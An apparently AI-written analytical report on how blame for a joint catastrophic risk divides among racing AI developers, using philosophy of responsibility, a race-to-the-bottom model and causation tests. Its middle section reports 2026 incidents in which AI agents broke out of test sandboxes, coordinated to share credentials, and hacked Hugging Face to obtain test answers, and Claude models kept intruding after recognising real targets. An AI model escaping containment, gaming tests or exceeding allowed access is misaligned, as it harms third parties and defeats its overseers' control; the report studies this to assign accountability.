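# How much blame one AI developer bears for catastrophic risk created by a race

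## Blame for separate harms and for a shared risk

Several companies and states are racing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, a developer is a company or state body whose AI systems are among the most capable. The developers are in a race in the sense that each one's speed, or the care it takes, depends on what the others do. Some of the people who run these companies think the technology could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI (Häggström 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). If a race makes catastrophe more likely than any one developer would have made it alone, then anyone who judges a single developer has to decide how the presence of the others affects its blame.

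In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by one corporate group, Union Carbide. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that the gas reached more than 500,000 workers and residents. An Indian compensation office handled the claims individually, and a government answer to the Lok Sabha (2011), the lower house of India's parliament, listed awards in 574,376 cases, including 5,295 for deaths. The harm was separable, meaning that investigators could trace it to one firm's conduct without asking what any other chemical company was doing.

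Several developers and states would contribute to a catastrophe at the end of an AI race. The risk of it is a joint risk, meaning that its probability depends on the conduct of several developers together. Häggström, a mathematician, gives a simple example of how such a risk builds up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and he puts his own at 2%. Suppose every developer treats 2% as tolerable for each new model. If the chances are independent, humanity survives *n* releases with probability 0.98 to the power *n*, which drops below one half at the 35th release. Five developers could reach that point with seven releases each. No single release would carry a risk above 2%, and each developer's own releases would create a risk of about 13%,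 but together the five would have made extinction more likely than survival.

The difference from Bhopal is still one of degree. Some industrial harms also came from many producers, and even at Bhopal the parent company tried to shift blame to its Indian subsidiary, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*.

### Four things that blame can mean

People use the word "blame" for at least four things, and a judgement of one developer goes wrong if it confuses them. Causing an outcome means bringing it about, which a storm can do to a flood without being at fault. Imposing a risk means exposing people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Deserving blame, or culpability, comes in degrees and depends on what an agent did, knew and could have done. Owing compensation means having a duty to pay for damage.

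Philosophers distinguish kinds of responsibility in slightly different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) separates causal responsibility from blameworthiness, and both from a forward-looking responsibility to remedy a harm and stop it recurring. The ethicist of technology Ibo van de Poel and colleagues list five senses of responsibility and separate blameworthiness from liability, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*.

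Causing harm, owing compensation and deserving blame do not always go together. A sober, careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury and may owe money for it, but may deserve no blame. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has injured nobody and owes nothing, but still deserves plenty of blame because he did something wrong. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility in synthetic biology, makes wrongdoing a condition of blame and adds that neglecting a responsibility for the future can count as wrongdoing.

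Compensation may also differ from blame because it divides a fixed total. Union Carbide deposited $470 million in February 1989, according to the Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals' *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster*. If a second company had shared liability for that sum, each dollar it paid would have reduced Union Carbide's share by a dollar. Much of the dispute over joint risk is about whether blame has a fixed total too.

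In an AI race, blame for imposing a risk matters most. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so no developer has caused one and there are no victims to compensate. After the worst outcome, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

People can be judged for taking a risk even if no harm follows. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a bridge that has begun to lift, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If the driver did this against the passengers' wishes and landed safely, the passengers would still have every reason to be furious. The Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, is a real example. Physicists on the project had worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged ignition very unlikely, though they were not fully confident in the argument, and the project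 went ahead. Häggström judges the people in charge by what they knew at the time, even though physicists now know that ignition was impossible and that, in one sense, the test put the planet in no danger.

Risk in this sense is relative to the evidence an agent had or should have gathered. Whether a developer is to blame for imposing a risk therefore depends on whether it had good grounds to think its system safe, not on whether harm happened to follow.

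AI is harder to judge than the taxi. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a given model causes a catastrophe, and the hoped-for benefits are far larger than five minutes. The taxi driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the people they may be endangering. Yet giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, a difficulty that Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. So it cannot always be wrong to impose some risk on people who have not agreed to it. Häggström would put the burden of proof on developers, who should show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. That seems right, since developers choose to build these systems and know most about them.

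*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a paper on how people judge causes, distinguishes retrospective responsibility for what has already happened from prospective responsibility for preventing bad outcomes. Blame for a risk is partly retrospective, because the developer has already acted, and partly prospective, because any harm is still in the future and the developer can still change what it does.

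### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave the standard account of why blame is hard to place when many people contribute. Thompson, a political theorist, argued that so many officials shape a government policy, in so many different ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. This is called the problem of many hands. Two common responses are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and to blame the body as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility and preferred the ordinary tests for a person, which are whether the official helped to cause the outcome and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2004) points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that these tests allow one official to be more at fault than another without implying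 that fault matches shares of compensation.

A developer in a race is most likely to offer ignorance or compulsion as an excuse, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) accepts each only within narrow limits. Ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular check can still be blamed if the executive should have known that such mistakes were probable when the crew had strong incentives to hurry. Officials who claim compulsion by saying they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their range of options. Thompson's example is a regulator who perhaps had to allow deep-water drilling but could have insisted that the companies spend more on safety. Likewise, a developer may be in a race it did not start and still decide how much testing to do before a release.

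Van de Poel and colleagues define the problem more strictly, as one that arises when a collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of its individual members can, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports. Under Thompson's definition, the guilty individuals may exist but be hard to identify, whereas under van de Poel's there are none to find. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that philosophers have been too quick to declare such shortfalls, and attribute the error mainly to method. Thompson leans the other way in later work, arguing that even after investigators have blamed every individual as far as they fairly can, the scale of an organisational disaster may exceed anything those people did.

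The sinking of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost 200 people, shows the problem inside one firm. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) recounts that an inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, but that no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths.

Blaming the company itself would close that gap, provided a company can deserve blame. The philosopher Peter French argued from 1979 that it can, because a firm has internal structures for making decisions and acts intentionally through them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*. Christian List and Philip Pettit added in 2011 that a group's decisions can be independent of its members' own. List illustrates this with a court of three judges, who must decide whether a defendant did a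 certain act, whether a contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. The defendant is liable only if all three answers are yes. Each judge answers no to a different question, so each would individually find the defendant not liable. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so a court that votes question by question must find the defendant liable. In List's account, a group is fit for blame if it can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it does. Firms and states can meet these conditions. Manuel Velasquez objects that a firm's members bring about its actions, so the firm cannot be responsible for them. John Hasnas objects that punishing a firm inevitably hurts innocent people, though this is more an objection to punishment than to agency. The dispute continues, but judging a developer presupposes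 that it is an agent, so this section assumes that a firm or a state body can deserve blame in its own right.

That deals with the gap inside each firm but not the gap between firms. No larger organisation makes decisions for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their rivals together, so there is no other agent to take any blame that the separate developers escape. States are in a similar position. The international lawyer Nollkaemper (2016) observes in *Political Economy and the Responsibility of States* that responsibility can become diffuse when several actors cause a single harm by acting in parallel, but considers this more likely when states act in concert.

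List denies that pedestrians caught in an accidental stampede form a responsible agent. Van de Poel and colleagues describe a case between such a crowd and a responsible agent. They call it an occasional collection, meaning agents who have no common aim but whom others can reasonably expect to organise to avoid harm. The description fits the leading AI developers fairly well, since their heads have signed the same warning. If it does fit, the individual developers must bear the blame for a failure to organise. Virginia Held made the underlying point in 1970, in a passage that List quotes: if an unorganised collection is responsible for a failure, it seems that each member is responsible too, whereas this does not follow for the members of an organised group.

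### Three answers

There are three candidate views on the further question of how much blame each member bears. Suppose four campers light fires in a dry wood during a fire ban. Three light small fires, each with a 1% chance of spreading, and the fourth builds a bonfire with a 5% chance. The chance that the wood burns is a little under 8%.

On the shrinking-share view, each agent's blame falls as more agents contribute. Nollkaemper quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who wrote that as more people share responsibility, each individual's part "diminishes proportionately". In the simplest version, each of the four campers bears a quarter of the blame. If a fifth camper lights a fire, each share drops to a fifth.

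On the whole-blame view, each contributor can be fully to blame, however many others there are. *Who is responsible* gives the example of two assassins who agree to shoot the same victim at the same moment. Neither is less responsible just because the other's bullet would have been enough to kill. Likewise, each camper is as much to blame for endangering the wood as a lone camper with the same fire would be.

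On the apportionment view, each agent's blame depends on a measure of what that agent added to the harm or risk. List describes a version for members of a group, in which those who knowingly make a big difference bear a lot of responsibility and those who make a small one bear little. On this view, the camper with the bonfire deserves about five times as much blame as each of the others. A fifth fire doesn't change that ratio unless it changes how much the existing fires add. The measure is easy to choose here because the fires spread separately. If one fire could set off another, the campers would need a rule for dividing the danger that came only from the combination.

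Judging one developer takes several steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier. The first is to explain how competition between developers produces the risk, and the second is to ask whether this developer is a cause of that risk at all. If it is, the developer may answer that someone else would have built the same thing. That defence needs testing before asking whether blame divides among the developers and, if it does, how to calculate one developer's share. Court decisions that split liability among many producers offer a check on the theory, though the judges were mostly dividing money. The next step is to examine the developer's own conduct: whether its safety rules loosen when rivals move ahead, and what it did to slow or end the race. The last step is to decide what the developer can be blamed for, given all of this.

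## Working out how a race produces the risk

A developer can deserve blame for a joint risk only if its conduct affects that risk, so the first step is to find out how it does. A developer can raise the total risk in three main ways and lower it in one, and it may well do several of these at once.

The most direct way a developer could cause a catastrophe is for its own system to fail or be misused. A system fails if it does serious harm that nobody at the developer intended, for instance by breaking into other organisations' computers. Misuse means that a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon. Both dangers would exist even if the developer had no rivals.

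A developer may also push its rivals to cut safety work. If it releases a model every few months, a competitor that tests each model for half a year falls behind. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers were getting far less time to study models while American companies raced to bring them to market. It also cites the sharply rising cost of computing power, so competition may explain only part of the pressure on testers.

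Third, a developer can speed up the whole field. Its published methods save others the research, staff who leave take their knowledge with them, and a commercial success draws investors to its competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that companies entering a market late can free-ride on the leader's research. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, July 2026) reported that many people estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the leading closed ones. Users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards, so a dangerous capability may soon spread beyond careful developers. But the size of the gap doesn't show how much of the followers' progress came from the leaders' work and how much they would have worked out for themselves.

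The route that lowers the risk is spreading safer practice. A developer may publish a better test that rivals adopt, or show that a careful company can also make money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has tried to start one. A developer that makes this claim is judging its own conduct, and the benefit has to outweigh the risk it adds by the other routes.

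### A model of a race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how rivals push each other to cut safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The higher *µ* is, the more the outcome depends on ability rather than on cutting corners.

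The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The easiest case is when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which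 lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

The formula also shows why extra teams are dangerous. They reduce what each team loses by cutting safety, without changing what it gains. A team with nine rivals would probably have lost the race anyway, so it has little to lose by taking the risk.

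Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble and the strong ones are more careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows: its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

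| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. So even in this simple model, the number of developers alone doesn't show whether another one has raised the risk.

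The model leaves out a lot, including any danger that would exist without competition. In the model, a team with no rivals takes full precautions because it has nothing to gain by skimping. Häggström's example of many releases at 2% each makes the opposite assumption, that danger builds up release by release without any competitive pressure. A real race probably involves both kinds of danger.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single finish, after which only the winner's precautions matter. Events in 2026 fit this assumption poorly. One of the models behind the July attack on the company Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and several other developers also had lapses during tests. Any team, even a losing one, can do damage long before anyone has won.

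The model fixes capability at the start, but Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This could increase or reduce safety. A leader whose advantage keeps growing has more room to be careful. But if an early lead is likely to become permanent, developers have more reason to skimp on safety to get it.

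The result about information needs the most qualification today. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities. By 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was publishing comparisons of leading models' hacking skills, which puts developers closer to the bottom row of the table. That row concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, but knowledge of their failures may well reduce the risk. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic found similar incidents and stopped its hacking tests.

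### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, start from companies' ordinary commercial reasons to be careful. They call an AI system responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable and accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. Meeting that standard takes money and time, because developers have to test the system, study its likely effects on society, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project.

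In most industries, three things make companies bear such costs: customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that award damages, and regulators. Askell and colleagues think all three are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they can't easily avoid a dangerous one. Many of the people at risk are also not customers. The same was true in 2018, when Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A company tends to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders because it doesn't bear the full cost of that harm.

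Competition makes this worse if being first is valuable. A careful company may lose customers, scarce staff and computer chips to a faster one. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would still prefer less risk. If so, the companies have a collective action problem, in which each would like everyone to be careful but has a reason to hurry if it can't rely on the others.

They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

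- the developers trust each other
- all of them gain a lot if all cooperate
- a developer that cooperates alone loses little
- a developer that cheats while others cooperate gains little
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates

Some of these conditions match parts of the earlier model. A high *µ* means that a team gains little by skimping while the others are careful, and a low *e* means that it loses little if a careful rival wins. Unlike the earlier model, Askell and colleagues treat the conditions as things developers can partly change. Companies can work together on safety research, correct false beliefs about what rivals are doing, let outsiders inspect their work, and reward those who keep to common standards. This matters for blame because a company that could have improved the conditions and didn't is in a weaker position to complain about them.

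Askell and colleagues openly simplify too. They often treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that the assumption could become self-fulfilling. They concede that coming second is often better than coming first, which would leave much less reason to rush. They also point out that the race may have no finish line, with companies just trying to stay ahead. The pressure to rush would then be strongest when the gap between them is small.

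In 2019 the claim that rivalry would reduce safety work was mostly a prediction, but there is now some direct evidence of how a leading developer weighs speed against care. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened New York Times story, reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further protection.

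This shows haste, but the reported reply mentions a release date and no rival, and a company without competitors can have release dates too. In a Chinese report of the same story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), Joshua Saxe of the AI security company Abundant Security comments that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its own systems. This informed outsider's opinion supports the prediction but doesn't prove it.

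The legal incentives may also be getting stronger. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that by November 2026 a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into OpenAI's conduct.

### The attack on Hugging Face

These inquiries concern a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whose platform stores AI models and data for more than 18 million developers. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The case is a useful test of separability because it looks at first like one firm's accident.

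OpenAI (2026) explains that it was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. To find the upper limit of their ability, it weakened their tendency to refuse such tasks and left off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into the company's systems to get them, using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

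OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Nguyen and colleagues put together a timeline from the published reports:

- On 26 May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission, and did not shut anything down.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. About 1,200 agents had turned an internal tool into a message board, where they exchanged credentials and ways of breaking into systems. Staff advised that the test could continue.
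- On 5 July another alert showed that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the same tool. OpenAI made partial fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- From 10 to 13 July, 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July, and on 29 July it found one last version still running.

Sabin (2026) likewise reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

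The harm to Hugging Face is therefore separable, like the harm at Bhopal. Investigators can trace it to decisions at OpenAI without knowing what Google or Meta was doing that week. Nguyen and colleagues want them to look no further than those decisions. They object to calling the agents "rogue", because people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards, and they see no evidence that the company could not have controlled its agents. According to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, many critics of the industry likewise blame other AI incidents on the companies' own security lapses.

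But other developers had similar lapses. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had left the models with internet access that both companies believed was blocked. In one case, a model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of an organisation's data, and kept going after recognising that its target was real. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a further case in September. Meta had already become the third major developer to admit to a similar lapse, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and Google then did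 the same.

People disagree about whether these cases show an industry-wide problem. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and wants every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them. The law firm Lowenstein was more cautious after the first two disclosures, saying that they "do not establish an industry pattern". In November 2026 four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with OpenAI's agents but seeks a court order to stop all five companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, takes a position in between. According to 杨, Kokotajlo blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but thought that other AI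 companies were not much better.

The later disclosures weaken Lowenstein's point, but less than the same number of independent breaches would. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue. Four companies that share a testing contractor can share a mistake even if none of them rushed because of the others. The attack on Hugging Face seems to be separate, since it began in OpenAI's own internal test and the models had to break out. So the similar cases show that weak containment was common, but they are poor evidence that competition caused it.

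The two sides also partly address different questions. Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI is responsible for the July attack, however careless its rivals are. Amodei is more concerned with the next attack. No one was hurt in July, but he fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If several developers run tests like these, the chance that at least one such group escapes depends on all of them, so the risk is joint even though investigators could trace each escape to a single firm.

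### Four example races

Real developers probably affect the risk by several routes at once, which makes it hard to see what each route implies for blame. This section uses four invented races to consider each route separately. Each race has up to three developers, A, B and C, and the total risk is the chance of an AI catastrophe over some fixed period. If no developer takes part, the risk is zero. The figures are purely illustrative.

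| Race | One developer | Two developers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate accidents | 10% | 19% | 27.1% |
| 2. One is enough | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3. Pressure | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 4. Careful entrant | A: 5%; B or C: 20% | A with B or C: 18%; B with C: 30% | 25% |

In Race 1, each developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, regardless of what the others do. The total risk from three developers is 27.1% rather than 30%, because adding their individual risks double-counts cases in which more than one fails. Escapes from testing would follow this pattern if each developer's lapses were independent of the others'. They are not independent when developers share a contractor, because one mistake can affect several developers at once.

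In Race 2, any one developer is enough to create the danger. Suppose that a dangerous technique will spread to everybody as soon as someone discovers it, that any developer in the race is sure to discover it, and that there is a 20% chance that the world can't cope. Adding a second or third developer then leaves the risk at 20%. A field in which followers catch up within months is somewhat like this, though in practice a second developer would usually make the discovery happen sooner.

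Race 3 is closest to Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that in Race 3 even a lone developer carries some risk. Three developers that each kept to a 5% risk and ignored one another would create a total risk of about 14%. The total is 30% because each cuts safety in response to the others, as if each one's risk had risen from 5% to about 11%. More than half of the total risk therefore comes from the developers' effects on each other, and an inspector who looked at each developer separately would have trouble saying which of them was responsible for that part.

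In Race 4, A is more careful than B and C, and they copy some of its methods. If A enters a race with B alone, the total risk falls from 20% to 18%, and if A enters a race with both B and C, it falls from 30% to 25%. But A is still dangerous, because it would raise the risk from zero to 5% if nobody else were building AI. A company that hopes to start a race to the top is in effect claiming to be A. There is little evidence for that claim so far. Anthropic urged other labs to search their records as it had done, but it had begun its own search only because of OpenAI's accident.

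## Testing whether one developer is a cause

If a developer's rivals would have created the danger anyway, the developer can say that its own work made no difference. Philosophers and lawyers have examined that claim mostly through simpler cases. In one from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), two people, X and Y, shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim.

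Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose X and Y both shoot someone, and either wound alone would have been fatal. The victim would have died even if X or Y had not fired, so under this test neither of them caused the death.

The shooting is a case of overdetermination, in which more causes are present than the outcome needs, so removing one changes nothing. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that such cases are not rare and that attempts to repair the but-for test fail. One repair is to describe the outcome more precisely, as a death by two bullets, which could not have happened without both shots. But if the description also mentions the victim's hat, the hat becomes a cause of death too. Another repair is to test the two shots together. If neither had been fired,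 the victim would have lived, so the pair is a cause. But the same test also counts X, Y and an innocent bystander, taken together, as a cause.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a better test in 1959, which Richard Wright refined in 1985 and named the NESS test. Conduct is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the outcome. X's shot, the victim standing in the line of fire, and nothing in the way were together enough for the death. Without X's shot, the remaining conditions in that set are not enough, so X is a cause. The same reasoning makes Y a cause. The set used to test X can omit Y's shot, even though Y also fired, because its conditions were enough without it.

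The test also works if nobody's contribution is enough alone. Suppose three people vote for a harmful measure that needs two votes. None of the three votes meets the but-for test, but each is a necessary part of a pair that was enough to pass the measure, so all three are causes.

Wright and Puppe disagree about whether a small contributor is a cause. Suppose a harm needs 20 units of pollution, and one factory releases 20 while another releases 10. Wright counts the small factory as a cause, because its 10 units plus any 10 from the large factory would have been enough, and it makes no physical difference which factory supplied which units. Puppe does not, because the large factory's pollution was enough by itself and the small factory's was not. A small AI developer competing with a much larger one may be in the small factory's position.

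### The tests applied to the four races

In a race, the outcome to explain is the risk itself. In Race 2, any one developer creates the whole 20% risk, so the risk would have been just as high without A. The same is true of B and C, yet there would have been no risk if none of them had taken part. Under the NESS test, A is a cause because its work, the ease with which the dangerous technique spreads and the weakness of the world's defences are together enough for the 20% risk, and the other two conditions are not enough without A's work. B and C are causes for the same reason.

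The table applies both tests to A in each race.

| Race | Risk with all three | Risk without A | But-for test | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate accidents | 27.1% | 19% | Cause | Cause |
| 2. One is enough | 20% | 20% | Not a cause | Cause |
| 3. Pressure | 30% | 15% | Cause | Cause |
| 4. Careful entrant | 25% | 30% | Not a cause | Cause of a risk of at least 5%, but of no higher level |

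The tests agree in Races 1 and 3, so overdetermination is a problem only in some kinds of race. Race 4 is harder because A's presence lowers the total risk, so A is not a but-for cause of the danger, yet A's own systems are enough for a 5% risk whatever B and C do. That makes A a NESS cause of the risk being at least 5%. A is not a cause of any higher level, because B and C would reach it without A. This seems a fair description of a careful company in a dangerous industry, but it doesn't show whether the company did more good than harm by entering.

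The NESS test counts many things as causes. Oxygen is a cause of every house fire, and the companies that supply developers with chips and electricity would be causes of AI risk. Wright and Puppe narrow the question by asking whether the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct was a cause, rather than the conduct as a whole. Suppose a developer skips a safety test and its model later escapes. If the test could not have detected the flaw that allowed the escape, skipping it was careless but did not cause the escape. An investigator therefore has to identify what the developer did wrong before asking whether that wrong caused the harm.

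### When one developer gets there first

In pre-emption, unlike the case of the two simultaneous shots, one cause acts before another can. Wright and Puppe imagine a victim who drinks a lethal poison with no antidote, then is beheaded with an axe before the poison works. Under the but-for test, again no one is a cause, since either the axe or the poison would have killed the victim without the other. Under the NESS test, only the axe is a cause, because the poison's effects never progressed as far as death.

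One difficulty is that a lethal dose without an antidote guarantees death, so in one sense the poison was sufficient. For this reason Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, examine pre-emption closely, although they consider Wright's account the most successful of its period. Wright and Puppe answer that a set of conditions is sufficient in the relevant sense only if every step of the causal process took place. That gives the right result, but anyone applying the test then needs to know a good deal about how the death came about, so the test can help organise the evidence but can't replace it.

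Suppose A discovers the dangerous technique in Race 2 in March and it spreads at once, while B would have discovered it in June. A caused the spread and B did not, however reckless B's research was. B may still deserve blame for the risk it took.

A's three-month head start may also have made things worse, if governments or safety researchers would have used that time to prepare. In that case A increased the danger even by the but-for test. Wright and Puppe object to adding a date to the description of a harm just to make that test work, and they are right if the date is irrelevant. If nobody would have used the time, A can say only that B would soon have done the same, which is the replacement defence and needs a separate answer.

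### Wrong as one of a set

Parfit keeps the but-for test for harm. In his moral sense of the word, an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it, so neither X nor Y harms the victim. He argues that each still acts wrongly, because an act that harms nobody can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

Parfit's best-known example involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer exactly as before, but now no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

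Parfit thinks that each of these "harmless torturers" acts as wrongly as before, and gives two possible reasons. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer causes a thousand tiny increases, which together equal the suffering one victim used to endure. If it can't, each torturer acts wrongly because of what they all do together. Parfit believes that unnoticeable harms exist but rests his case on the second reason because fewer people would dispute it.

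The second reason requires a rule about who is in the group. Suppose that X tricks someone into drinking a painful poison, and that Y can save another person's life only by doing something that will kill the poisoned victim at once and painlessly. If X and Y had both acted differently, the victim would have lived. But Parfit points out that the same is true of X, Y and Fred Astaire. His rule is that the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The group includes both of the simultaneous shooters in that case, but only X in the poisoning. In Race 2 the group is all three developers, since any one of them still racing would be enough to create the danger.

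The rule fails when there are more contributors than needed, as Parfit saw in a case where five people carry out a rescue that needs only four. Suppose there are three developers, and any two of them would be enough to create the danger. The danger would disappear if any two held back, so there are three equally small groups that could remove it, and no reason to pick one over the others. Nefsky reports in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit later admitted that the rules for who belongs to the group exclude the acts they were meant to cover.

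Nefsky also raises a more basic objection, that it's unclear why an act that makes no difference to a harm should count among the acts that cause it. Someone who says an act is wrong because it belongs to that group has to explain why belonging makes it wrong, as well as which acts belong.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whom Nefsky discusses, thinks that people take part in a collective action if they intend to do their part in a shared project. This fits assassins who have agreed on a killing, but not AI developers, who are trying to beat one another. Kutz accepts that much environmental damage doesn't involve a shared project either. Nefsky suggests that Kutz's view might still extend to such cases, because people can often join a project to prevent the damage. Even then, his account mainly shows that participants owe some response to the harm, such as an apology or help with repairs,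 and doesn't clearly show that they should have acted differently.

Petersson also considers whether acts belong to the same set because they share some causal feature. The NESS test could supply that feature. In the case of the spare developer, all three developers are causes because each completes a pair that is enough for the outcome. The test would also make Y a cause of the poisoned victim's death, which seems right because Y killed the victim, though Y was justified. So the test can identify who is in the set, but each member's choice still has to be judged separately.

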